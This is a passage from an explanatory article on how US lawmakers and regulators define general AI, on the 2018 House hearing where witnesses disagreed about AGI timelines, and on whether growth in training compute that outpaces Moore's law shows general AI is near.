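# How policymakers judge how near general AI is, and how trend comparisons shape the debate

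## What do officials mean by narrow, general-purpose and general AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for computer systems that do things people need intelligence to do, such as recognising a face or translating a letter. Governments have plenty to decide about the systems already in use, from privacy to the safety of driverless cars, but they also have to decide how much attention to give general AI, which does not exist yet. General AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), would match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks. A legislature can reasonably leave it to its successors if it is forty years away, but not if it is five years away and a law takes three years to pass.

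Few legislators can judge the technology for themselves, so they rely on witnesses, government agencies and short comparisons that are easy to repeat. One example is the claim that AI grows "faster than Moore's law" (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years). The US Congress has the fullest public record of these exchanges.

Any estimate of how near general AI is depends on what the speaker means by the term, and officials have no settled vocabulary. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, written for members of Congress, the Congressional Research Service found no single, widely agreed definition even of AI itself. In *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for legislative staff, Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026) assume that no definition is correct in itself and that drafters choose one to suit a purpose.

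### Four terms

Narrow AI does one task or a small set of tasks. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, gives AlphaFold as its example in a glossary for policymakers. AlphaFold, a program from the company DeepMind, predicts the structure of proteins, work that once took scientists years, but it cannot do unrelated tasks such as drafting a letter.

A general-purpose AI model handles many different tasks without being designed for each one. The same glossary gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which people used to write letters, fix computer code and explain the terms of a lease. In the European Union, the term is a legal category and does not imply human-level ability.

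There is no system that experts agree is general AI. The same is true of superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at nearly everything. A chess program that beats every living player is superhuman at chess, but it is still narrow AI.

### How a definition reaches a member of Congress

Members of Congress often meet these terms at committee hearings, and the procedure affects which definitions they take away. On 26 June 2018, two subcommittees of the House science committee held a joint hearing on general AI. The printed record, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2018), shows the usual sequence. Committee staff first send members a charter, a short memo that states the hearing's purpose and lists the witnesses. The purpose in 2018 was to understand the state of the technology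 and "the difference between narrow and general intelligence". Each witness files written testimony, which can run to many pages, and then gets five minutes to speak. Each member then has five minutes for questions and answers. Members can send further written questions after the hearing, and the replies are printed in an appendix. One witness in 2018, Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon University, missed the hearing because of a medical emergency, but the record includes his testimony and his answers to follow-up questions.

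Timothy Persons was chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and evaluates federal programmes for Congress. He told the members that narrow AI means "task-specific" applications, such as tax software or face recognition, and that general AI means a system with intelligence "on par with or possibly exceeding that of humans". His written statement adds that the system must perform at that level "across the range of contexts in which humans interact". With only five minutes to speak, he left out this condition, so members who only listened had to infer the breadth from the contrast with "task-specific".

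The subcommittee's chairwoman, Barbara Comstock, had already defined AGI as "intelligent behavior across a range of cognitive tasks". She considered a machine that excels at poker but cannot park a car to be narrow AI. She mentioned *The Matrix* and *The Terminator* to help her colleagues picture AGI.

### The official wordings side by side

Six months before that hearing, members of Congress introduced a bill that defined general AI. The FUTURE of AI Act, or *Fundamentally Understanding The Usability and Realistic Evolution of Artificial Intelligence Act* (2017), would have set up a federal advisory committee on AI. Its sponsors introduced it in the House on 12 December 2017. The Senate version, the *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017*, went to the Commerce Committee the same day and got no further. The bill defined general AI as a "notional future" system, according to the text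 reproduced on the legal news site JD Supra. A commentator on Mondaq, another legal site, thought the distinction between narrow and general AI "nice but unnecessary" because nobody was about to build general AI.

Much of the bill's wording on plain AI reappeared in the defence act that became law in August 2018, but its separate definition of general AI did not. Adams and colleagues recount that the act gave Congress its first legal definition of AI. One of that definition's five parts includes neural networks (programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules), which by 2018 were running speech recognition on ordinary phones. A reader could mistake this part for a definition of general AI because it covers systems "designed to think or act like a human".

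Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief technology officer, also appeared at the 2018 hearing. His statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, tied AGI to work that people pay for. Article 3(63) of the EU's 2024 AI Act covers general-purpose models but has no category for general AI. The text appears in *General-purpose AI models*, a guidance page from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator. In June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi gave members another description of general AI at *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), a hearing on competition with China held by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He also used *The Matrix*, this time showing a clip.

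| Who, when and which term | Key wording | What it measures | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUTURE of AI Act bill, 2017: general AI | "notional future" system, "at least as advanced as a person" in cognitive, emotional and social behaviour | Breadth and competence, feelings and social life included | JD Supra |
| Rep. Comstock, 2018: general AI | "intelligent behavior across a range of cognitive tasks" | Breadth | House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology |
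| GAO, 2018: narrow and general AI | Narrow: "task-specific". General: "on par with or possibly exceeding that of humans" | Breadth for narrow AI; competence for general AI, with breadth added in writing | House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology |
| OpenAI, 2018: general AI | "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Economic value, at better than human competence | Brockman |
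| EU AI Act, 2024: general-purpose AI model | "significant generality"; "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" | Breadth, with no human yardstick | Bundesnetzagentur |
| Rep. Krishnamoorthi, 2025: general AI | "meets or exceeds human capabilities and can take action without human intervention" | Competence and autonomy | House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party |

The definitions vary most on autonomy. The first page of Brockman's testimony describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A few pages later, he gives a "working definition" with the same economic test but no mention of autonomy. Krishnamoorthi made autonomy central, which fits his speech about a machine army that has escaped human control. A system that outperformed humans at most economically valuable work, but only acted when a person told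 it to, would meet OpenAI's working definition but not Krishnamoorthi's.

Definitions of general AI also differ in which humans they compare the machine with. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight definitions that forecasters use. One that is common in expert surveys compares the machine with a typical human in most professions, while another compares it with the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. None of the official wordings in the table makes clear which humans are meant, and the choice can change a forecast by years.

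### Breadth and competence

Brockman wrote in his testimony that people usually separate narrow from general AI by whether a system can do one task or many. He also asked whether the system can solve hard tasks or only easy ones. A system can be broad without being very competent, or the reverse.

By his own figures, neural networks reached around 98 per cent accuracy on a difficult image-sorting benchmark in 2017, compared with about 95 per cent for people. They outperformed humans, but only at a single task. A chatbot that gives passable answers about tax, poetry and plumbing is instead broad but mediocre. General AI, on most of the definitions above, needs both breadth and competence.

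Brockman went on to argue that, in practice, systems become more general as the problems they solve get harder. OpenAI had ended up building more general learning systems to solve harder problems, because the machine had to learn more for itself. This is only partly convincing, because in 2018 it was mostly the method that was general. The same kind of network could learn to sort images or recognise speech, but each trained network did the job it had been trained for. A very narrow system can also solve a very hard problem, as AlphaFold did.

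A single general-purpose model can now do many jobs, but its competence is uneven. Sarma and colleagues use the word "jagged" for systems that are exceptional in some domains and struggle in others. A legislator who hears that AI has beaten experts at a difficult task has learned something about its competence on that task, but should still ask what else the same system can do.

### One model under every definition

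Although stronger models have followed it, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is a good test case because it has a published score on one of the more careful AGI scales.

It is plainly a general-purpose AI model under the EU's definition, since *Recital 99* of the EU AI Act gives large generative models, which produce text, images or sound, as the typical example. Under Comstock's definition, taken literally, it is already AGI because it behaves intelligently across a range of cognitive tasks. She surely did not intend that, given the films she had in mind, but her definition sets no level of performance that would rule it out.

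GPT-5 fits neither of the GAO's two definitions. It is far too versatile to count as task-specific, and nobody has shown that it matches humans across the contexts in which they interact. The gap between the definitions did no harm in 2018, when almost no systems fell into it, but today's best-known AI products do.

Language models do not meet OpenAI's definition of general AI, because much paid work is physical and they cannot fit a boiler or nurse a patient. This result is not clear-cut, since the definition leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means, as Sarma and colleagues point out. Language models also fall outside the 2017 bill's definition, which describes general AI as a "notional future" system and, read literally, excludes any system that already exists.

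Models of this generation fit one part of Krishnamoorthi's definition more clearly than the other. Software agents built on them act for long stretches without a person approving each step. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, according to Sarma and colleagues. The company Anthropic released that model three months after GPT-5. Whether such a model "meets or exceeds human capabilities" depends on which capabilities one checks.

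Hendrycks and colleagues produced the published score, using a method that Sarma and colleagues describe. The method divides human cognition into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts psychological tests to measure a machine on each. It put GPT-4 at 27 per cent of the way to AGI and GPT-5 at 57 per cent, with serious weakness in long-term memory. A stronger model would presumably score higher, and it would be harder to judge whether it met the GAO's and OpenAI's definitions. The definitions would still give different results, because they measure different things.

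### Why "general-purpose" and "general" get mixed up

The terms "general-purpose AI" and "general AI" are nearly the same, and so are their abbreviations, GPAI and AGI. The EU's AI Act adds to the confusion by requiring general-purpose models to show "significant generality". In the Act, this means only that a model can do many distinct tasks competently, but in most other settings the phrase would suggest AGI.

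Lawmakers singled out general-purpose models for a practical reason unrelated to human-level ability. Adams and colleagues compare the change from narrow to general-purpose AI with the step from a calculator to a computer. Unlike a calculator's maker, a computer's maker does not know what customers will do with the product. The same is true of a general-purpose model, which other firms build into products its developer never sees. More parties then influence how the product behaves, and liability becomes harder to assign. This is also why *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act distinguishes the model from the AI system, the finished product that contains it. The EU identifies the largest developers by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which does not measure human-level ability either.

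A legislator who takes "general-purpose" to mean "general" will wrongly conclude that human-level AI is already on sale and that Europe already regulates it. The opposite mistake, taking "general" to mean "general-purpose", can make a law far too broad. At the June 2025 hearing, Krishnamoorthi announced an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to humans. Such an act would bind every maker of a capable chatbot if it used Comstock's definition, but nobody if it used the 2017 bill's definition, read strictly. American drafters can now rely less on agencies to settle the definition later, because the Supreme Court's 2024 Loper Bright decision ended the doctrine under which courts deferred to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

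Some evidence suggests that officials' recommendations depend on how they define AGI. Sarma and colleagues report that in wargames held in 2024, participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. Their account doesn't separate the two factors, so it doesn't show how much the definition mattered on its own. They also warn anyone who plans to wait for AGI before acting that systems that fall short of it on every definition could still be dangerous in cyberattacks or biological research.

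The term AGI has also entered US law. Section 1535 of the defence act for 2026 creates a steering committee of senior Pentagon officials. According to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, the committee's remit includes policy on evaluating and governing both advanced AI and AGI. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

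## What happened when Congress asked in 2018 how far off general AI was?

At a hearing of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on 26 June 2018, two of the witnesses disagreed about how far off general AI was, and a member asked them why. The hearing ran from 10:37 a.m. to 12:24 p.m., according to the printed record. The members spent a few minutes of that time on the disagreement.

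Barbara Comstock, who chaired the research subcommittee, answered the question before any witness had spoken. "As it turns out, we are decades away from realizing such AGI systems," she said, without giving a source. She mentioned Elon Musk's warning that AI posed "vastly more risk" than North Korea and wondered whether people might one day lose control of their machines. This sounded far-fetched to her, but she noted that scientists were discussing it. She said her constituents had more immediate worries, such as cybersecurity, privacy and jobs. Putting these first made sense if general AI was decades away. She had cosponsored a bill on AI and the workforce, and that same day she was introducing another to reauthorise the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

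Four other members made opening remarks, and none of them put a date on general AI. Daniel Lipinski, the senior Democrat on Comstock's subcommittee, thought growing computing power was quickly extending what AI could do. He expected Congress to face the questions that science fiction raises about humans and intelligent robots "a little further down the line". Lamar Smith, who chaired the full committee, was more interested in China, which by some accounts was investing $7 billion in AI through 2030. Randy Weber, who chaired the energy subcommittee, pointed out that a Department of Energy supercomputer had been ranked the fastest in the world the day before. Marc Veasey cited a forecast that AI would create 2.3 million jobs by 2020.

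### What the witnesses said first

The first of three insights Persons offered from the GAO's work was the distinction between narrow and general AI. In his one sentence on timing, he said general AI was "unlikely to be fully achieved for decades, if at all". He then discussed narrow systems that already beat people at specific tasks, as well as jobs, regulation and training. He believed AI would transform the economy even if the technology stopped advancing that day.

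He was more careful in his written statement, where he wrote that "some observers believe" general AI is unlikely for decades. When he spoke, he left out that attribution and added "if at all". Members who only listened therefore heard a firm estimate from Congress's own audit agency and did not learn that it came from unnamed observers.

Greg Brockman of OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company, said he would explain why general AI "might actually be in reach sooner than commonly expected". He began by saying that AI systems are built on data, computing power and algorithms (the procedures by which a system learns). He argued that data was becoming less of an obstacle because newer systems relied less on examples labelled by hand. One of OpenAI's recent networks had learned by reading 7,000 books. In his written testimony, Brockman added that researchers can also manufacture data, for example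 by simulating a robot to produce as much training material as their computers have time to generate.

His case rested mainly on computing power. OpenAI had recently published a study of the largest training runs, the long computations in which a system learns from data. The computing used in them had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. He expected this growth to continue for another five years with hardware that already worked. He asked the members to imagine a phone battery that lasts a day. After the same growth it would last 800 years, and five years later it would last 100 million years. The comparison illustrates how much computing goes into a system, but it doesn't show what the system will be able to do.

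He claimed less about algorithms, saying only that understanding would improve in the near term. On whether all this would be enough to produce general AI, he said, "We don't know the answer to this question today," but given the pace of progress "we can't confidently rule it out".

Brockman also sharpened his message when he spoke. He had written that it was "unwise to be too confident in either direction", which warns against assuming either that general AI is near or that it is far. Aloud, he warned only against assuming that it is far. The disagreement between his written statement and Persons's was fairly small. Persons reported that some observers expected a wait of decades, and Brockman thought general AI could come sooner than most people expected but that nobody should be sure. People in the room heard a sharper contrast, with "decades, if at all" followed by "sooner than commonly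 expected".

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and Google Cloud's chief scientist for AI, spoke last. She appeared for AI4ALL, a nonprofit that brings teenagers from under-represented groups into AI research. She gave no date either, but her written statement contains the hearing's most concrete account of what AI in 2018 could not do. She wrote that most of AI's recent success had come on a narrow range of problems with plenty of labelled examples. A captioning program from her own laboratory once described a photograph as a man riding a horse when both were statues. Algorithms were also poor at generalising from a few examples, which people do easily.

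Her list of missing abilities bears on how far off general AI is, since each one would have to be developed first, but no member asked her how long that might take. She wanted AI to help people in their work instead of replacing them. Her example was sensors that would track hand hygiene in hospitals, because infections caught there kill more than 90,000 people a year.

### Lipinski asks why they disagree

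Comstock went first and asked how AI might change education and how universities and industry could work with government on AI. Lipinski, who went next, had noticed that Brockman and the GAO disagreed about how quickly general AI could come. He asked Brockman why, and whether the GAO was missing something. He also asked Persons to respond.

Brockman began his answer by saying that he did not know the GAO's report well enough to comment on it directly, although he had mentioned in his written testimony that OpenAI took part in the study. He then complained that people argued about general AI from emotion and intuition, and echoed Lipinski's call for "science-based" policymaking. As evidence, he cited the growth in computing used for the largest training runs, which had increased 300,000-fold over a period in which Moore's law would have given a 12-fold increase. Including the next five years,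 he expected total growth of about ten orders of magnitude, or a factor of ten billion.

He said this "doesn't mean that it's going to happen soon", only that nobody could rule it out, and that for the next five years "we're in a fog". The next section considers whether growth in computing supports even this much.

Persons did not dispute any of the figures, and he agreed that computing power, data and better algorithms were coming together. But he said many people in the field were "mildly skeptical" about how fast general AI would arrive. He explained that the problem was enormously complex, that looking at every facet of a large body of data was easier to talk about than to do, and that human intelligence was hard to imitate when nobody had properly defined or understood it. He added that the experts the GAO consulted mostly saw AI as a way to make people better at what they do.

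Brockman and Persons were answering different questions. Brockman addressed whether anyone could rule out an early arrival, and described how fast one ingredient was growing. Persons explained what people in the field expected by describing how hard the job was. Both could easily be right. If the true chance of general AI by 2028 had been one in ten, for example, it would have been unlikely within the decade, which is consistent with what Persons told the members, but still too likely to rule out, which is all Brockman claimed.

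Follow-up questions could also have exposed gaps in their answers. Brockman did not say how much computing general AI would need, so his listeners could not tell whether a factor of ten billion was far too little or more than enough. Persons's point about definitions is also a reason to doubt long forecasts, because if nobody understands intelligence well enough to say what building it involves, nobody can be very sure that it will take decades. "Mildly skeptical" is much weaker than "decades, if at all". His remark about helping people in their work concerns how they will use AI, which has little to do with when a more capable kind will exist.

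Lipinski had five minutes. He cut Persons off in mid-sentence, apologised for being short of time, and asked how AI would affect employment. A member with more time might have asked each witness to give a probability and a year, or to name a result in the next two years that would change his mind.

All three witnesses were as uncertain about AI's effect on jobs as they had been about general AI. Brockman said that people overestimate how quickly technology changes things in the short term. Persons admitted that "nobody really knows" the effect on jobs. Li, who had just spent days in an intensive care unit with her mother, described nurses who do hundreds of different tasks in one shift, some of which a machine could take over. Persons named an agency that might collect better data on jobs, the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but none that might collect data on the arrival of general AI.

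### What the GAO's estimate rested on

Lipinski understandably assumed that the GAO's view came from a study. The study was *Artificial Intelligence*, a technology assessment that the GAO began in January 2017 and published in March 2018. The agency interviewed specialists, reviewed the literature and, with help from the National Academies, held a two-day forum of 21 experts in July 2017.

The forum focused on AI in cybersecurity, driverless vehicles, criminal justice and financial services. The speakers included a criminologist, a patent lawyer, a financial regulator, the policy director of Toyota's research institute, several computer scientists and Jack Clark of OpenAI. The agenda had sessions on the benefits of AI, the obstacles to achieving them and messages for policymakers, but none on when general AI might arrive. The assessment's stated aim was to describe developments in "the relatively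 near future".

The GAO makes the timing claim twice in the text, each time attributing it to "some observers" and giving no footnote. It explains that "forum participants" means at least two of the people in the room contributed to a point, but it does not define "some observers". A reader therefore cannot tell who they were, how many there were or whether any of them attended the forum. The GAO also warned that the views in the document were not necessarily those of every participant, or its own.

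The claim was stated more firmly each time. In March it was presented as the view of some observers. In June Persons stated it in his own voice. Comstock, who may have taken it from the GAO, presented it to her colleagues as settled. The assessment was respectable work on the questions it covered, and the estimate may well have been what most researchers would have said at the time. But the estimate was a passing remark in a study of other things, and in the hearing it served as one side of a debate. Persons later came close to saying this in a written reply to Comstock, printed by the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, where he explained that the assessment "did not explicitly focus on narrow AI versus AGI".

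Near the end of the hearing, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, said that the GAO had assembled a good set of experts, but that was a year ago and their opinions on AI were already a little dated. On Brockman's figures, the largest training runs would have grown about tenfold between the forum and the hearing. Foster asked whether anyone on the panel thought Congress had enough technical capacity to deal with issues like this. He wanted Congress to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which had given it quick technical advice for decades until it lost its funding in the 1990s.

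### What the other members took from it

Nobody returned to Lipinski's question, though several members asked related ones. Weber asked how anyone could train workers for new jobs if the technology was moving as fast as Brockman thought. Brockman replied that he did not think "we have much ability to change the timeline", and that it was best to study the trends and prepare. This was a large assumption for an AI laboratory executive to put to people who fund research and pass laws, but Weber did not challenge it. He asked whether the new jobs would be worth the upheaval, and then whether losing the lead in AI would hurt the United States. All three witnesses said yes to both questions.

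Veasey asked how seriously to take the doomsday scenarios. Brockman told him that thinking about general AI in 2018 was like thinking about the internet in the late 1950s, when someone told about Uber would have been baffled and nobody would have thought to build in security. He expected a similar story to play out in much less than the 60 or 70 years the internet took. That was the closest he came to a schedule, and it covered how fast things would change but not when the change would start. Persons agreed that there were real risks but cautioned against "assuming far more than where we actually are in the technology".

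Elizabeth Esty of Connecticut said Brockman's account of this growth made Moore's law "look puny" and that general AI was the issue that mattered most to her. She did not mention the modest conclusion Brockman had drawn from the comparison. Her questions were about diversity among AI developers and whether the field needed centres for ethics.

Foster was the member best placed to judge that comparison. He had used neural networks to classify particle collisions in the 1990s, and during a recent government shutdown he had worked through part of a tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. He said the algorithms had not changed much since his days in physics, but the difference in computing power was "breathtaking". He expected a huge leap forward even if nobody had a brilliant new idea. His experience supports the part of Brockman's argument about the past, since old methods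 had become far more useful on faster machines, but it doesn't show how much further the same methods would go.

### The proposal to measure progress

Brockman mainly asked the government to start measuring progress in AI. He said it needed to know how fast the field was moving and which capabilities were likely to arrive when, so that it could plan with forecasts instead of intuition. In writing, he recommended "neither panic nor a lack of caution". He objected to established figures who tried to calm the public by calling general AI unfathomably far off, and he wanted money spent on finding out where the field stood and what might slow it down. OpenAI was already helping with the AI Index, a Stanford project that collects data on the field.

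Brockman also thought measurement could help diplomacy. A government that measures AI needs a team to do it, and that team will want to compare methods with its counterparts abroad. He thought such exchanges were the most practical way to begin international coordination, which he considered necessary for general AI and harder to achieve in a hostile climate.

Jerry McNerney of California asked what such a measure would look like, and whether Congress needed a new agency for it. Brockman said it didn't. He welcomed talk of giving NIST the task, and he thought the GAO and DIUx, a Pentagon unit that works with technology companies, had made a start. DIUx had released satellite images and run a public competition to analyse them best. He said government could hold more contests like that on problems its departments wanted solved, and could set up standard environments where universities and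 companies would test their robots.

The proposal made sense whether general AI was five years away or fifty, and it needed no new bureaucracy. It would also have given Congress its own figures on the pace of progress. The only ones presented at the hearing came from OpenAI, and they supported OpenAI's argument.

The contests Brockman described to McNerney were less useful for judging progress toward general AI than he suggested. A contest on satellite images shows how well programs read satellite images. A legislator could see steady or rapid progress in a hundred such contests and still not know whether any single system was becoming able to do most of the tasks. Brockman's own figure of 300,000 measured the computing used, not performance on tasks. Li, who had built one of the field's best-known image benchmarks, did not comment on the idea. McNerney then asked about the electricity grid.

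### The absent witness and the written answers

Carbonell, the witness who fell ill, had worked in AI for more than 40 years. His written statement, in the record of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, is the only testimony that discusses the question of timing in light of the field's history. The four founders of AI met in 1956 convinced that computers would reproduce human thought in the near future, but the problem turned out to be far harder than they believed. Carbonell was equally critical of the pessimists, and listed "AI is impossible" among the common myths. Philosophers had wrongly claimed that a machine would never become a chess champion, understand speech or drive in traffic.

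Carbonell wrote that "time and much research will tell" whether general AI can be achieved. He called it an aspiration and used driving to illustrate what progress towards it would involve. A person who has learned to drive a car can usually manage a small truck after a few awkward moments. Software trained to drive a car would probably crash the truck, because the camera sits higher and the vehicle brakes and turns differently. In 2018 engineers had to retrain such a system from scratch. Researchers were working on "transfer learning", which would let a system keep what still applies and adjust the rest, and Carbonell considered it a small but important step towards general AI.

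This would have helped Lipinski more than either answer he received, because it identifies a missing ability that a later Congress could check for. Carbonell also said that the most reliable prediction extends current trends into the near future. Brockman's five-year projection for computing roughly fits that description, but a confident claim about what will or won't exist in several decades doesn't.

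After the hearing, Comstock sent all four witnesses a question about which line of research would best advance general AI and who should carry it out. She did not ask when it might come, but Carbonell called general intelligence a "still distant goal" in his reply. He favoured solving its components one by one, which he thought would leave "ample time" to weigh the ethics. Brockman wrote that progress would need the intellectual setting of a university, the resources of industry and the flexibility of a start-up. Li advised against making general AI the focus at all. She wrote that researchers disagreed on whether the distinction between AI and general AI was necessary or even made sense, although the committee's staff had called the hearing to explain that distinction.

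Foster had told the witnesses he would also write to ask them where he could find the best information on how quickly AI was coming. The printed appendix has one question from him to Carbonell and one to Persons, both about patents.

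## Does computing that grows faster than Moore's law show that general AI is near?

At the 2018 hearing, Greg Brockman compared a 300,000-fold rise in the computing used for the largest AI training runs with the 12-fold rise expected under Moore's law. His figures were roughly right, and they were a good reason to expect AI to change quickly. But they could not be used to predict when general AI would arrive, and the growth did not continue at the pace he expected.

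### What each trend measures

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on an integrated circuit was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years, as PC Gamer's *OpenAI boss suggests there's the equivalent of Moore's law for AI* recounts. People often restate the law as computing power doubling every two years or, as Brockman did, every 18 months, although the number of transistors on a chip is not the same as the speed of a computer.

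His other trend came from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a blog post published six weeks before the hearing. OpenAI estimated how many arithmetic operations went into training each of a set of well-known AI systems. This total, the training compute, depends on how many chips the developers used and for how long, as well as on how fast each chip was. OpenAI thought training compute was the number most likely to track how powerful the best models are.

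The series starts with AlexNet, a 2012 program for sorting images, which its makers trained on two graphics chips in five to six days. The system that used the most computing is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go. OpenAI counted the operations directly when a paper gave enough detail. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by the training time and usually assumed that the chips ran at a third of their top speed. It aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true figure, which is a small error compared with a 300,000-fold increase.

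The choice of systems mattered more. OpenAI picked well-known results that had used a lot of computing for their time and came with enough information to estimate it. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of systems at 15, so one unusual system at the end of the series could change the trend a good deal.

### Checking the arithmetic

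Anyone can check claims like Brockman's with one formula:

growth = 2^(elapsed time ÷ doubling time)

Something that doubles every year grows eightfold in three years, because it doubles three times. A 300,000-fold increase requires about 18.2 doublings. At 3.5 months per doubling, that takes about 64 months. Over the same period, a quantity that doubles every 18 months doubles about three and a half times, growing roughly 12-fold. Brockman's two multiples are therefore consistent with each other.

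They do not quite fit the "six years" he mentioned to Congress. Over 72 months, doubling every 3.5 months would give growth of about 1.6 million-fold, and doubling every 18 months would give 16-fold. He had probably rounded up, since the systems in the analysis date from 2012 to 2017.

OpenAI later revised the post. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, had copied out the original opening, which used doubling times of 3.5 months for AI compute and 18 months for Moore's law, and put growth under Moore's law at 12-fold. The revised version uses 3.4 months and two years, and OpenAI says Moore's law would then have given only 7-fold growth. (The formula gives about 6, a small discrepancy given the rounded inputs.) AI compute outgrew Moore's law by a factor of 25,000 in the original and about 43,000 in the revision. Nearly all of that change comes from using a different popular version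 of Moore's law.

OpenAI also added older systems, going back to 1959. Before 2012, the computing used to train them doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law. Sevilla and colleagues found much the same with a larger dataset, so the trend does seem to have changed around 2010 to 2012.

### Why AI compute outgrew Moore's law

Better chips explain only part of the growth in computing. OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014, most of the results it looked at used one to eight graphics chips. From 2014 to 2016, the large-scale results used 10 to 100.

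Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, has separated the causes of this growth since 2018. Chip speed grew about 1.4-fold a year, the number of chips in a training run 1.7-fold, and the length of the run 1.5-fold. Chip speed, the factor most like Moore's law, therefore doubled about every two years, which is roughly the pace of Moore's law. The rest of the growth came from buying more chips and running them for longer.

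A haulage firm that buys ten times as many lorries can carry ten times as much freight without the lorries getting any better. The amount of computing used can likewise grow because buyers spend more. Under Moore's law, buyers got more computing each year for the same money, so the trend could continue for decades without bigger budgets. A trend that depends on rising budgets has to slow down once buyers can't or won't keep raising them.

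Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a different comparison in a 2025 essay quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog. Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, whereas Moore's law gave a doubling every 18 months, and called the AI trend "unbelievably stronger". This comparison is fairer than Brockman's because both trends describe what a buyer gets for the money. But it concerns the price of abilities that AI already has. A legislator could reasonably use it to predict how widely people will adopt today's systems, but not when a system will match people across most cognitive tasks.

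### From computing to ability

Training compute is an input, and it can be only loosely related to how general a system is. AlphaGo Zero, the system that had used the most computing in OpenAI's data, could only play Go, which made it narrow AI under any of the official definitions.

The post also lists recent results that needed little computing. One is the Transformer, a network design introduced in a 2017 paper, which developers later used to build GPT-3, GPT-4 and most other language models. By OpenAI's figures, training it took about 1/20,000 of the computing used for AlphaGo Zero. The Transformer was arguably the more important of the two 2017 results for general AI, but a chart of the largest training runs would not have included it.

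More computing usually improves AI systems. OpenAI wrote that within many existing areas, more computing "seems to lead predictably to better performance", though it conceded that huge amounts sometimes just expose the weaknesses of current algorithms. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade came from larger scale. It considers training compute the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities. A large rise in compute is therefore a good reason to expect better systems, but only testing can show how much better they are and at which tasks.

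To get from a growth rate to a date, a forecaster also needs to know how much compute general AI requires. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a summary of research on such forecasts, the forecaster first projects how much computing developers will have in a given year, then compares that with a target. The projection depends on the cost of computing, how much developers spend and how efficient their algorithms become. The researcher Ajeya Cotra produced one well-known set of targets by estimating the compute needed to train systems that perform like the human brain. The forecast may also rest on the strong scaling hypothesis, the idea that enlarging one particular design would be enough to produce general AI and that this design may already exist.

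Brockman told Congress how fast training compute was growing, but not how much general AI would need. Suppose it needed 1,000 times as much compute as the largest training run in 2018. With a doubling every 3.5 months, developers would have reached that in just under three years. If it needed a trillion times as much, the same growth would have taken almost twelve years. If it also needed an idea that nobody had yet had, the growth rate could not have been used to predict a date. Brockman himself left this possibility open in his written testimony, where he asked whether general AI would have to wait for "some future algorithmic or hardware breakthrough".

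The same figure can support longer timelines. *On AI and Compute*, a forum post about OpenAI's analysis, describes how the trend at first looked like evidence that powerful AI was closer than people thought. One could also conclude that the progress of 2012 to 2017 was very expensive. If it took 300,000 times as much computing to get from sorting photographs to mastering Go, progress might slow sharply once budgets stopped growing so fast. Which reading is better depends on how much ability each further doubling of computing adds, and the compute trend does not measure that.

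### What Brockman's argument did establish

Brockman claimed only that nobody could confidently rule out general AI in the near term, and he had a reasonable case. For most of the years since the 1950s, the computing behind AI had grown no faster than Moore's law, but since 2012 it had grown faster. In 2018 the obvious argument for a long wait was that researchers had been promising human-level machines since the 1950s and had always been wrong. Because conditions had changed, those failures were a weaker guide to the next ten years than they seemed. Anyone still sure that little would change needed a reason to think that far more computing would make little difference. Persons cited the difficulty of the problem, but Comstock gave no reason.

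Training runs also had plenty of room to grow in the short term. OpenAI believed that the hardware for the largest runs had cost single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. A large company could afford much bigger runs if it expected to profit from them. OpenAI concluded that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon, but warned that past trends were "not sufficient to predict how long the trend will continue", or what would happen in the meantime. This was more cautious than the five-year forecast Brockman gave Congress.

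### Did the growth continue?

Two weeks after the hearing, Carey (2018) objected in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing at this speed would soon become unaffordable. Three and a half years later, Lohn and Musser (2022), researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calculated in *AI and Compute* that if the trend continued, a single model would need every graphics chip in every data centre for three years by the end of 2025. They wondered whether the trend was "even still alive".

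The growth in computing did not continue at its original rate of a doubling every 3.5 months. Researchers have since measured it over different periods and with different sets of systems, and none of the later estimates below comes close to that rate.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, largest training runs | 2012 to 2018 | 3.5 months, later revised to 3.4 | About 11-fold |
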